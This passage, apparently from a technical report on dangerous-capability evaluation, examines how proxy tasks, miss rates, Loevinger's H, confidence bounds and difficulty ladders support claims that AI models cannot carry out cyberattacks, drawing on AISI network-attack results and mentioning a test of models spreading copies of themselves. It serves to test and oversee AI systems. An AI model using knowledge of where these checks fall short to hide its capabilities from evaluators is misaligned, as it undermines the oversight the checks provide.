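This approach has a weakness, because the steps models have mastered may differ in kind from the ones they haven't. A proxy that was reliable for finding software flaws may not work for evading a team of defenders. Newer models may also have been trained on published solutions to older tasks. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) checked for this by comparing success on tasks from before and after the models' training cutoffs, and found no significant difference. Evaluators can run the same check on their own proxy, though with few tasks it could easily miss a real effect.

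A simulated environment comes closest to a complete attack. AISI's practice network The Last Ones has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path, which AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours. But AISI's networks contain no active defenders or defensive software, and setting off an alert carries no penalty. When a model gets stuck, AISI cannot tell from progress alone whether the model lacked the cyber skill for that step or the ability to keep a long plan going.

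Realistic simulations also tend to be run on few models because each run is expensive. McFadyen and colleagues had results for ten models on capture-the-flag exercises but only five on The Last Ones. If few of the models complete the whole attack, evaluators can use an intermediate milestone as the stand-in, but this leaves the later steps unmeasured.

### The task-similarity index

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes a way to put a number on the resemblance between two tasks. Experts rate each task on 18 features, including the expertise it requires, its use of biology or programming, and how detectable it is. If the proxy has ratings p_k, the target has ratings t_k, and w_k is the weight of feature k, the similarity is

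S = Σ w_k p_k t_k / (Σ w_k p_k × Σ w_k t_k).

The formula needs to be fixed before use, because doubling every weight halves S even though the features' relative importance stays the same. Dividing by √(Σ w_k p_k² × Σ w_k t_k²) instead would remove this problem and give two identical tasks a similarity of 1.

This change would not fix a deeper problem with the index. S stays the same when the two tasks swap places, so it can't show which is harder. A high score can also hide important differences. In the paper's biological example, the tasks have similar ratings on most features but very different ones on the four that describe risk. For example, the proxy scores 0.2 for its potential to scale up, while the target scores 0.8. With equal weights, the repaired formula still gives a similarity of 0.90.

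The paper reports a similarity of 0.78 for this pair and converts it into an 88% chance that the proxy is valid. The conversion uses constants assumed for illustration. With those constants, two tasks with no similarity would have a 68% chance.

The paper's suggested bar for a proxy is an out-of-sample R² above 0.25, measured on results that weren't used to fit the prediction. This corresponds to a correlation above 0.5. The bar in the paper's appendix is much lower, a correlation of 0.25, which is an R² of about 0.06. Both bars concern how much a model helps people, so they may not apply to a model working alone.

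Neither threshold is high enough to support a claim that a model can't do the target task. The next table shows the miss rate at different values of R², assuming that scores on the proxy and the target are jointly normal and that one model in five can do the target task.

| R² | Miss rate if 50% of models pass the proxy | Miss rate if 95% of models pass the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 36% | 2% |
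| 0.25 | 22% | 0.4% |
| 0.64 | 5% | below 0.1% |
| 0.81 | 1% | below 0.1% |

At the suggested minimum R² of 0.25, more than a fifth of the capable models fail a proxy that half of all models pass. Lowering this miss rate to 1% would require an R² of about 0.81. A very easy proxy, like Proxy B in the invented population, misses far fewer capable models at the same R², so evaluators should limit the miss rate instead of setting a minimum R².

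### From the stand-in to the target step

Calibration establishes an order between the proxy and the stand-in. Nobody has measured the order between the proxy and the target step, so extending the result from the stand-in to the target still rests on argument. The similarity index cannot replace this argument, because validating the index for a given target would require results on that target.

The argument is strongest if every model that can carry out the target step can also do the stand-in. Suppose this is true, and let n_S be the number of models that can do the stand-in and n_T the number that can carry out the target step. Then

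miss rate for the target step ≤ miss rate for the stand-in × n_S / n_T.

If every model that can do the stand-in passes the proxy, every model in the population that can carry out the target step passes it too. If a few fail, the miss rate for the target step can be much higher than the miss rate for the stand-in. Suppose two of 40 models that can do the stand-in fail the proxy, a miss rate of 5%. If only eight of the 40 can carry out the target step and both failures are among them, the miss rate for the target step is 25%. In practice, the number of models that can carry out the target step, n_T, is unknown.

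A stand-in harder than the target step is more dangerous, because some models may be able to carry out the target step but not the stand-in. The calculation excludes those models, however many of them fail the proxy.

Evaluators should therefore list every known difference between the stand-in and the target step and judge whether each one makes the target step harder or easier. For example, active defenders make a real network harder to attack than a simulated one, but an attack is easier if the attacker can choose the weakest of many victims or get help from a skilled person. If even one difference makes the target step easier, a model that fails the stand-in may still be able to carry out the target step.

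Evaluators should also run the model under test on the stand-in when they can. If the model fails the proxy but passes the stand-in, the proxy result no longer supports the claim that it can't do the harmful step. If it fails both, the stand-in result also supports the claim.

They can also calibrate the same proxy against two kinds of stand-in. Suppose the miss rate is 2% against a simulated network but 20% against a step that models have recently mastered on real software. The miss rate depends so heavily on the stand-in that the 2% figure gives little reason to trust the proxy for a target step that nobody has run.

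## Counting the models that break the expected order

Once evaluators have chosen a set of models, a proxy, and a stand-in, they can check the ordering assumption by counting *order violations*, which are models that pass the stand-in but fail the proxy. A low count can be weak evidence for the assumption, because only models that pass the stand-in can be violations, and usually few models in the population do.

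### Building the two-by-two table

1. Before running anything, write down what counts as a pass on each task.
2. Run every model several times on both tasks.
3. Sort the models into four groups by which tasks they passed.
4. Count the models that passed the stand-in and failed the proxy, and divide by the number that passed the stand-in. The result is the miss rate.

Suppose evaluators test 40 models. Twenty-four pass the proxy, 10 pass the stand-in, and one of those 10 fails the proxy.

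| | Pass the proxy | Fail the proxy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the stand-in | 9 | **1** | 10 |
| Fail the stand-in | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Total | 24 | 16 | 40 |

The miss rate is 1 in 10. The 30 models in the lower row don't affect it.

Evaluators have to set the pass marks before they see the results, because they could otherwise remove a violation by moving a mark. Suppose a model passes the stand-in if it succeeds at least once in ten runs, and the violating model succeeded twice. If the evaluators then raise the mark to three successes, that model no longer counts as capable. If the other nine capable models still pass, the miss rate falls from 1 in 10 to 0 in 9, although no model has changed.

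Repeated runs separate models that can't do a task from models that sometimes fail at it. If a model solves the proxy in a fraction p of its runs, it fails k runs in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.7, that is 30% for one run and 0.8% for four. Repetition helps less when a model makes the same mistake every time. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) tested four models on hard tasks, where they averaged less than 40% correct. In 69 cases a model acted differently from run to run, and in 27 of those at least one run was correct. In another 61 cases the model acted consistently, and in 52 of those it was wrong every time. Evaluators who see the same wrong approach in every run should change the prompt or the tools before they record a failure.

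The one-success rule is unsuitable for tasks that a model can pass by luck. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a model that guesses at random has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten runs. If the stand-in can be passed by guessing, the rule will count models that can't do the task as capable, and they may show up as false violations.

Single runs can produce violations even when one task contains the other. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems*, wrote pairs of questions in which the harder one requires everything the easier one does and more. One easy question asks for the total number of bedrooms in two houses with three bedrooms each. The harder version adds that each bedroom has two windows and asks for the number of windows. Their consistency score is the probability that a model answers the easy question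 correctly, given that it answered the hard one correctly. One minus the score is therefore a miss rate, but it is calculated for one model across many pairs of questions, whereas a calibration uses many models and a single pair of tasks.

GPT-4 Turbo had the best average score, 92.2%, which is a miss rate of 7.8%. It missed 3.2% of the time in mathematics and 11.9% in code. The weakest model missed 49% of the time. Yang and colleagues traced some of GPT-4's failures to irrelevant information in the question and to misreadings. All of these models are now old, and the score is based on single answers, so every slip counts as a miss. Even so, a proxy that is necessary in principle can produce misses in a test that allows only one attempt.

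The consistency score suggests a version of the miss rate that needs no pass marks. If model i succeeds at the stand-in in a fraction q_i of its runs and at the proxy in a fraction p_i, the miss rate is

Σ q_i (1 − p_i) / Σ q_i.

Counting each model in proportion to its success rate on the stand-in task avoids arguments about thresholds, but it gives little weight to models that rarely succeed. A model that completes the task once in 20 runs counts for a twentieth as much as one that always completes it, yet an attacker who can keep trying may need only one success. A table of passes and failures is therefore usually the better choice for supporting a claim that a model lacks a capability.

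Yang and colleagues also saved money on commercial models by stopping early. They collected a minimum number of answers, then continued until they got a correct one or reached a limit. When one success counts as a pass, evaluators can stop at the first success without losing any information needed for the table.

### Guttman scales and Loevinger's H

Psychologists have long studied the same kind of violation in tests for people. In a perfect *Guttman scale*, everyone who passes a task also passes every easier one. *MOOCs Meet Measurement Theory* (He, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of counting, addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. On a perfect scale, anyone who can divide can do the other four, and anyone with a score of three can count, add and subtract but not multiply or divide. With only two tasks, a perfect Guttman scale is a table with no violations.

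Language models roughly follow this pattern. *Zipbench* (2026) plotted the results of 20 models on each of four benchmarks. Each model did well on easier questions and poorly on harder ones, with its success rate dropping around a level of difficulty that varied between models. Each curve covers many questions, so a model could still fail a particular question and pass a harder one.

The traditional measure of how well data fit a Guttman scale is the coefficient of reproducibility, which is one minus the share of responses that the total score predicts wrongly. By convention, a scale is acceptable at 0.90, but that threshold is far too lenient for two tasks. The 40 models give 80 responses, and each violation counts as two wrong predictions, because a total score of one predicts a pass on the proxy and a failure on the stand-in. Unrelated tasks would produce about four violations by chance,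 and the coefficient would still be 1 − 8/80 = 0.90.

Loevinger's H, a coefficient from the 1940s, corrects for chance. *A latent trait approach to measuring HIV/AIDS related stigma in healthcare professionals* gives the formula as

H = 1 − (observed violations / expected violations).

The expected number of violations is the average number there would be if passing one task were independent of passing the other. Ten of the 40 models pass the stand-in and 16 fail the proxy, so the expected number is 10 × 16 / 40 = 4. With one observed violation, H = 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. H is 1 if there are no violations, 0 if there are as many as expected, and negative if there are more.

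*Mokken scale analysis of mental health and well-being questionnaire item responses* (Stochl, Jones and Croudace, 2012) defines H as the covariance of two items divided by the largest covariance that their pass rates allow. In the example, this is 0.075 / 0.10, which is again 0.75. This definition is why H works where ordinary correlation failed in the population of 100 invented models. Proxy B had a correlation of only 0.19 with the target step, but that was the highest possible when 95 models passed the proxy and 40 could do the step, so its H is 1. Proxy A had a correlation of 0.57 and an H of 0.70.

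Not all coefficients inspired by H share this advantage. In *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026) measure how much of the variation in one question a rising function of another can explain. They use this to find questions with wrong answer keys, faulty grading or ambiguous wording, and it works even with few models and many questions. But for two positively correlated pass-or-fail tasks, the coefficient equals the square of their correlation, so Proxy B would score about 0.04, low enough to look like a faulty task, even though it never misses a capable model.

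H also has weaknesses as a test of a proxy. Its definition can be rearranged as

H = 1 − (miss rate / share of all models that fail the proxy).

The same H can therefore go with very different miss rates. Stochl and colleagues report a rule of thumb that a scale with H above 0.5 is strong. At an H of 0.5, the miss rate is 2.5% if 5% of models fail the proxy. If 70% fail it, the miss rate is 35%, so more than a third of the capable models would look harmless.

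Evaluators can also raise H by adding weak models. Suppose the two tasks are unrelated and the 40 models produce four violations, so H is 0 and the miss rate is 40%. If evaluators add 20 models that fail both tasks, the expected number of violations rises to 10 × 36 / 60 = 6 and H rises to 0.33, but the miss rate is still 40%. The same happens if the 20 models fail because their tools crashed on both tasks. Shared content can have a similar effect, for example if the proxy and the stand-in use the same unusual file format. *Violations of local stochastic independence exaggerate scalability in Mokken scaling analysis* describes this problem in questionnaires.

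Standard software can hide a reversed order because it usually treats the task with more passes as the easier one. In the earlier example of ten tasks and 50 models, 15 models passed the one-hour proxy and 31 passed the eight-hour stand-in. If all 15 also passed the stand-in, the evaluators' assumed order would have 16 violations and an H of about 0.26. The software would use the opposite order, count no violations and report an H of 1. Evaluators should therefore calculate H for the order stated in the inability claim and always report the miss rate beside it.

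### An upper bound on the miss rate

A miss rate of 1 in 10 is only an estimate from ten models. The true rate, meaning the rate among all models that could have been in the population, may be much higher. Evaluators can find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the count. For the example, they look for the rate m at which ten capable models would produce no more than one violation only 5% of the time:

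(1 − m)^10 + 10m(1 − m)^9 = 0.05.

The solution is about 39%, which is the one-sided 95% upper bound from the exact (Clopper–Pearson) method. So a proxy with an H of 0.75, which counts as strong under the rule of thumb, could still miss almost two in five capable models.

The bound greatly changes how an evaluator should read a failure. In the example, one of the 16 models that fail the proxy (6%) can do the stand-in. If the miss rate were 39%, with the share of capable models and the proxy's results on incapable ones unchanged, about 21% of the models that fail would be able to do it.

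If there are no violations among n capable models, the equation reduces to (1 − m)^n = 0.05, and the bound is

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Capable models, all passing the proxy | Upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

For more than about 30 models, 3/n is a good approximation. The last row uses the same calculation that gave Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's 299 failed attempts, but it counts models instead of attempts. Reaching 299 is far harder with models, because an evaluator can always run one model again but can't easily find 299 different models that can do a hard stand-in.

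A single violation raises the requirement considerably. To keep the bound at 5%, the evaluator then needs 93 capable models instead of 59.

These figures assume that the evaluators chose the proxy before seeing its results. Suppose they instead try 20 proxies on ten capable models and pick the best, and each proxy has a true miss rate of 26%. Each proxy has a 5% chance of showing no violations, so if their results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one shows none. Evaluators can allow for this by replacing 0.05 in the formula with 0.05/20, which raises the bound for ten capable models from 26% to 45%. Alternatively, they can choose the proxy on one set of models and calculate the bound on another, provided the second set doesn't consist of close relatives of the first.

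### Discounting related models

The bound also assumes that each model provides independent evidence, which closely related models do not. If a family has m members and the correlation between any two of their results is r, the variance of their average is 1 + (m − 1)r times what it would be for m independent models. Dividing the number of models by this factor gives the *effective sample size*:

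n / (1 + (m − 1)r).

*Hidden Clones* uses this formula to explain why related models have too much influence in a majority vote. With the paper's average correlation of 0.67 within families, the five models in its largest family are equivalent to about 1.4 independent models.

If 30 capable models, in six families of five, all pass the proxy and r = 0.6, they count as about 9 independent models (30 / 3.4). The bound on the miss rate rises from 9.5% to about 29%.

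| Correlation within families | Effective number of models | Upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 9.5% |
| 0.3 | 13.6 | 20% |
| 0.6 | 8.8 | 29% |
| 1 | 6 | 39% |

Official statistics use the same kind of correction, because people who live near each other also tend to give similar answers. NCHS, the US agency for health statistics, calculates exact intervals using the effective sample size. It finds that these intervals work well for proportions near zero and are generally conservative. *The SURVEYFREQ Procedure*, a manual page for the statistical software SAS, describes the method as substituting the effective sample size for the real one. NCHS also replaces percentages that are too unreliable with an asterisk. Evaluators with five capable models could similarly report the bound and omit the estimate.

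The correlation r is hard to estimate. It measures how correlated failures on the proxy are among models that can do the stand-in, so if none of those models fails, there is no data to estimate it from. Correlations from other tasks are only a rough substitute, because they include shared difficulty. The cautious choice is r = 1, which counts each family as one model.

The formula applies to families of equal size. If one family is much larger than the rest, an unweighted count can give less information than a count that leaves out most of that family. Suppose 15 capable models come from one family, with r = 0.6 within it, and another 15 come from 15 other families. Because half of them come from one family, the 30 models give only about as much information as 5.8 independent models. Keeping one model from the large family and discarding the other 14 leaves 16 independent models. With no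 violations, the bound falls from about 40% to 17%. Evaluators can get most of this benefit without discarding data by giving each member of a large family less weight.

Even models from different developers may not be independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The 0.77 figure is not suitable for calibration because part of the correlation comes from the task. An unexpected event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* avoids this problem by checking how often two models choose the same wrong answer. More accurate models agreed more often, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from Writer chose the same wrong answer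 on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the paper reports no known public connection between them.

A small correlation between families matters a great deal in a large population. If b is the correlation between models from different families, the effective sample size becomes

n / (1 + (m − 1)r + (n − m)b).

With b = 0.1, the 30 models count as about 5, and the bound is 45%. Adding more families can't raise the effective number above 1/b, or 10, so the bound can't fall below 26% even with no failures. Nobody has measured b for failures on a real proxy. A bound that treats families as independent is therefore probably too low, and evaluators should say which correlations they assumed.

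### The order in which models learn tasks

If models acquire skills in the same order, a proxy that comes before the stand-in in today's models will probably also come before it in future models. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, April 2026) tested whether the order is the same. Its *Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis* is that models learn skills in a stable order during training, and learn the parts of a task no later than the whole.

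They wrote simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "running" or putting a word in capitals, and chained some of them into composite tasks, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". They tested about 20 checkpoints from each of several models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, drawn from four families. They counted a task as having *emerged* at the first checkpoint where the model's accuracy passed a fixed threshold.

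With the threshold at 80%, the order in which tasks emerged had rank correlations of 0.64 to 0.93 across 45 pairs of models, averaging 0.81. Copying text came first, and multistep arithmetic and more complex reasoning came late. The models had different training data, so the agreement is fairly good evidence of a common order. Tasks that a model never learned were tied for last place, which may have raised the correlations somewhat.

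The results for particular tasks are less reassuring. The paper's results cover 76 composite tasks, though its methods section lists 38. Fifty-four of the 76 emerged no earlier than their components, 19 emerged before one component, and three emerged before both. So 22 composites, or 29%, broke the order at least once. If an evaluator had used a late component as a proxy and tested a checkpoint from after the composite emerged but before that component did, the model would have failed the proxy even though it could already do the composite task.

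The composites contain their components by design, so a model should learn the components first. All three composites that emerged before both components involve finding a first letter. The separate first-letter task gives the model a phrase such as "the cat went up the tree", while the composites use single words. Finding the first letter of a phrase may be harder. If so, the test of the component was harder than the step inside the composite, and a real proxy can likewise be harder than the step it is meant to test.

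Chance probably explains some of the other reversals. The task of capitalizing letters had only 26 questions, so one or two answers could decide whether a model passed 80% at a given checkpoint. The count may also miss some reversals. If a composite and its component emerged at the same checkpoint, the paper counts them as in order, although the composite could have emerged first during the long stretch of training before that checkpoint.

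Agreement between models depended heavily on how the researchers defined emergence. When they counted a task as emerging once a model reached a fixed accuracy, the average correlation across 36 pairs was 0.79 to 0.86, depending on the threshold. When they used a given fraction of the model's own best accuracy instead, the average fell to 0.50 to 0.53, and the lowest correlation was 0.08. Liu, Sun and colleagues suggest that a weak model can reach half of its own best score early in training without being any good at the task. Evaluators should therefore hold every model to the same fixed pass mark rather than one based on its own best score.

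The models were small by current standards, and most of the tasks can be answered with a word or short phrase, so the 29% can't be carried over to agents that spend hours attacking a network. But it is evidence against assuming that a proxy appears before the target step just because the target step seems to contain it.

A developer with checkpoints from a stronger model could repeat the test on a real proxy and stand-in, but this would do little to tighten the bound on the miss rate. If 20 capable checkpoints from one training run pass the proxy and their results have a correlation of 0.9, they count as only about 1.1 independent models.

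## Building a ladder of graded tasks

The two-by-two table shows whether a proxy comes before a stand-in, but a model that fails the proxy could be years away from the target step or only one release away. Evaluators can tell which with a *difficulty ladder*, a series of tasks graded from easy to hard that leads toward the target step. Each level is a *rung*. The highest rung a model passes shows roughly how close it is, and results from successive models show how quickly the gap is closing.

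### Drafting and correcting the rungs

Evaluators can draft a ladder from the top down, starting with the target step and removing one difficulty at a time. For a network attack, they might first remove the human defenders, then loosen the security settings, then plant a known weakness, and finally shrink the network to a single machine. If each rung differs from the next in only one way, evaluators are more likely to work out what stopped a model. Human completion times are good enough for a first ordering. Each rung should contain several tasks, so that one faulty task doesn't decide whether a model passes.

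Next, evaluators run the model population on every rung, but they don't need the same number of runs everywhere. AISI has released a tool called optstop that continues testing only where the results are still uncertain.

Suppose 30 models try a draft ladder of six rungs, and the evaluators have sorted the models into three groups of ten by their results on a separate set of tasks.

| Draft rung | Weak models that pass | Middle models that pass | Strong models that pass | Total |
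|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 28 |
| 2 | 5 | 9 | 10 | 24 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 9 | 19 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 11 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Rungs 3 and 4 are in the wrong order, because more models in every group pass rung 4 than rung 3. Ten models pass rung 4 and fail rung 3, while one does the reverse. If the two rungs were equally hard, a split that uneven would occur about 1% of the time, so the evaluators should swap them.

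Weak models pass rung 5 more often than rung 3, but strong models pass it less often, so the pass rates cross and no position on the ladder is right for both groups. The task may be faulty, easy to guess, or dependent on an unrelated skill. With so few models, the crossing could also be chance, so the evaluators should first add runs and similar tasks. If the rates still cross, the evaluators should repair or drop the rung.

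The corrected ladder has pass counts of 28, 24, 19, 10 and 1. The drop from 10 to 1 leaves a gap at the top, where the ladder needs to be most informative. Nine models pass the second-highest rung and fail the highest, and the ladder can't show which of them are closest to passing. The evaluators should write tasks with difficulty between these two rungs and test the population again.

Real ladders have similar faults. GPT-6 Astra solved more of Irregular's hard challenges than its medium ones, so an evaluator could merge those two levels until more models have tried them.

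Dropping rungs that don't fit the order also makes the tasks look more orderly than they are. Nobody has been able to check where the target step belongs, and it may fit as poorly as the tasks the evaluators dropped. Evaluators should therefore report how many rungs they moved or dropped, and confirm the new order on models they did not use to correct it.

### AISI's four levels

AISI has tested cyber skills since 2023, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on research on more than 30 frontier systems. AISI sorts its short cyber tasks, which it calls narrow tasks, into four levels of difficulty based on the experience a person would typically need to complete them. It uses 70 of its 96 tasks when comparing open-weight and closed models, so that new results are comparable with old ones.

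| Level | Typical experience needed | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Technical background, little cybersecurity | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1–3 years in cybersecurity | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3–10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

The expert level matters most for the strongest models, but it has the fewest tasks. Each one accounts for 12.5 percentage points of the average, so a single unusual task can noticeably change a model's score.

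Models have also climbed this ladder quickly. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task when it tracks progress over time. Without the limit, recent models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate how long a task they can handle. The limit keeps the ladder useful for comparing models, but AISI acknowledges that results under the limit understate what models can do. A failure under this limit is therefore weak evidence that a model is incapable of the task.

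Token limits can also distort the order of the rungs. In the tests AISI charted for Mythos Preview, models could use up to 2.5 million tokens on the two lower levels, and newer models could use up to 50 million on the two upper levels. A model may pass a harder task more often than an easier one if it gets 20 times as many tokens for the harder task. To compare rungs, evaluators should use the same limit on all of them or set the limits high enough that more tokens no longer help.

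The ladder also gives a rough idea of how soon open-weight models will catch up. GLM-5.2 lagged closed models by four months on the short tasks and just under seven on the simulated attacks. AISI found that the four-month lag held at all four levels, which is modest evidence that the levels rank open and closed models similarly. Open-weight models released from January to September 2025 had lagged by six to ten months.

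These lags suggest how long developers and defenders have, once a closed model passes a rung, before anyone can download a model that passes it. AISI cautions that open-weight models may not repeat the large jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on the same schedule.

### The Last Ones

The 32-step attack on The Last Ones, AISI's practice network, tests whether a model can combine many skills, from exploring the network to taking it over. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) collects results from several generations of models, and the table combines these with AISI's.

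| Model | Average steps completed | Runs that completed the attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.7 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | – | 6 of 10 |

GPT-4o had a budget of 10 million tokens, while the later models had up to 100 million, which explains part of its deficit. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's paper on seven models, found that performance kept rising as the budget grew, with no plateau. OpenAI's system card gives the figure of 2 in 10 for GPT-5.5, and AISI later reported 3 in 10. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* notes AISI's view that the recent gains are not limited to one model family.

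The two versions of Mythos Preview are easy to confuse. Anterola and colleagues list an average of 22 steps beside 6 completed runs in 10, but the average comes from the earlier version, which completed 3 in 10, and the 6 completed runs come from the later one. Ten runs each are too few to separate the versions on this test alone. If both had the same success rate, a difference at least this large would occur by chance more than a third of the time. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes the later version as much stronger and the earlier one as very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability.

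Average step counts can also mislead. Three of Mythos Preview's ten runs completed all 32 steps, and the other seven averaged about 18. The overall average of 22 therefore overstates how far the unfinished runs got. Evaluators should report where each run ended as well as the average.

### When position looks like difficulty

In a chain of tasks, a model can reach a later step only by completing the earlier ones. Fewer runs therefore complete the later steps, even if those steps are easy. An evaluator who ranks the steps by how many runs complete them will partly be measuring each step's position in the chain.

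The table below shows an invented chain of five steps. The second column shows how many of 100 runs by a mix of models completed each step when starting from step 1. The last column shows the results when the evaluators started the same mix of models directly at each step.

| Step | Completions in 100 full runs | Success rate among runs that reached the step | Success rate when runs start there |
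|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 81 | 90% | 88% |
| 3 | 24 | 30% | 28% |
| 4 | 22 | 92% | 65% |
| 5 | 20 | 91% | 80% |

Step 3 is by far the hardest, even though step 5 has the fewest completions. Most models can do step 5 if they get to attempt it.

Dividing by the number of runs that reached each step removes part of the error but adds a new one. Only 24 runs reached step 4, and most of them probably came from strong models, so their 92% success rate overstates how easy the step is for the whole group. Starting every model at step 4 gives a fairer figure of 65%.

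This matters for an inability claim because a model stuck at step 3 may be able to do everything after it. An attacker could do step 3 personally or buy access from someone else. A small improvement at step 3 would also let the model complete the chain, so its progress would look sudden even if its other skills had hardly changed.

AISI ran into this problem with Cooling Tower, its seven-step simulated attack on an industrial control system. The earlier version of Mythos Preview could not complete it, but AISI reported that the model had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network, so the failure did not necessarily show that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. The later version completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

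A fresh start would also help explain why GLM-5.2 stalled on The Last Ones. On average, it used slightly fewer tokens than any other model to reach step 7, and it kept pace with Opus 4.6 until it stalled at step 11. If evaluators started it immediately after step 11 and it still failed, the next step is probably too hard for it. If it succeeded, the problem was more likely the length of the attack or the number of tokens it had already used.

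A fair start partway through a task gives the model everything it would have gained from the earlier steps and nothing more. Evaluators make the step harder if they leave out a detail the model would have noticed on the way, and easier if they add a summary of what matters. They can run some attempts with the full record of an earlier successful run and others with only the necessary information. A large difference in results would show that handling a long record is part of the difficulty.

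Evaluators also can't assume that the hardest step in one attack is the hardest in another. Anterola and colleagues borrowed success rates from a ransomware scenario for a chain that ends in a network takeover. In the ransomware study, AI helped most with gaining access and running code, but on The Last Ones, models had the most trouble moving between machines and getting data out. When they varied only the rates for those last two stages, the estimated chance of completing the whole chain ranged from about 5% to 12%.

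### Milestones

Another weakness of counting individual steps is that the count depends on how finely designers divide the work. If they split one easy step into three, every model that gets past it gains two steps without becoming any more capable. McFadyen and colleagues instead score The Last Ones by nine milestones, each of which covers several of the 32 steps.

Google DeepMind also used milestones in its 2024 tests of whether models could spread copies of themselves, so a model that failed a long task could still get credit for the parts it had completed.

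Milestones make better rungs when they describe what an attacker has gained, such as control of a machine, rather than how. A model may reach a protected database by a route the designers didn't expect, and evaluators will underestimate it if it gets no credit because it skipped the intended milestones. Each milestone also needs its own intermediate starting point, because grouping steps into milestones doesn't remove the effect of their position in the task.

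### The hardened network

The Last Ones is small and weakly defended, so AISI built harder networks after Mythos Preview completed it. The hardest is Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the purpose of Zero Energy as testing whether models can find and exploit a way into the network that nobody planted.

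*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Eleven successes without a failure imply a true success rate of at least 76%, using the same 95% method as for the miss rate. Evaluators should also report how many runs did not finish and why, because a server crash is little evidence of ability, but a run that used up its budget may count as a failure.

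The test conditions affect where Zero Energy belongs on the ladder. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists several that made the attack easier than one on a well-defended company:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards.
- The network had automated protection on its machines, but no security team and no person or AI responding to the attack.
- One group of built-in Windows protections was off because it did not work well in the simulation.
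- The software lacked security updates from September 2026 onward.
- A configuration error let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer machines.

The configuration error in effect let the models start partway through the attack. Their success shows that they could do the later part, but not that they would have got through the outer machines first, as AISI intended. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same advantage, its failures are harder to explain by where it started.

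Other differences could make Zero Energy either easier or harder to attack than a real organisation. It had no real users and none of the old systems found in most organisations, both of which can give an attacker more ways in. It also had no cloud identity services, which change the task in ways the test did not measure. The models had to achieve only one narrow goal. AISI noted that better scaffolding, a larger budget or human guidance could improve their results.

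Zero Energy clearly separates GPT-5.6 Sol from the two Astra models, but it can't show how far above this rung the Astra models are. GPT-6.2 Astra was faster and cheaper, with medians of 15.4 hours and $168 per run, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. To see how much more difficulty either model could handle, AISI would need a harder rung, such as one with active defenders.

### How far apart the rungs should be

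A correctly ordered ladder can still fail to give a warning if its top rung is too close to the target step. Suppose evaluators place models' ability and tasks' difficulty on one scale, as an item response model does, and count a model as able to do a task if its ability at least equals the task's difficulty. Suppose also that the top rung is at 5.0, the target step is at 5.8, and the best available model gains 1.2 units with each release. Because that gain exceeds the gap of 0.8, a single release can take the best model from below the top rung to above the target step.

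Today's best model is at 4.9. It fails the top rung, and the developer reports that it can't even pass the last test before the target step. The next release is at 6.1, so it can do both the top rung and the target step. Because no release passes the top rung but fails the target step, the developer gets no warning.

If today's model had been at 4.3, the next would have been at 5.5, and the developer would have had one release's warning. With a gap of 0.8 and a gain of 1.2, the chance of no warning is 1 − 0.8/1.2, or one in three, assuming a model is equally likely to be at any distance below the rung, up to one release's gain.

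Evaluators who want a warning of at least k releases should choose a warning rung so that

gap to the target step ≥ k × a + e,

where a is the largest plausible gain from one release and e allows for error in the estimated difficulty of the target step. For two releases' warning, with a = 1.2 and e = 0.6, the gap should be at least 3.0 units. The warning rung would then be at 2.8, far below the top rung in the example.

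More frequent testing would have helped. If the developer had tested four evenly spaced versions for each release, ability would have risen by 0.3 between tests, and at least two tests would have fallen in the gap between 5.0 and 5.8. Adding rungs in that gap wouldn't have helped, since the next release would have jumped over them too.

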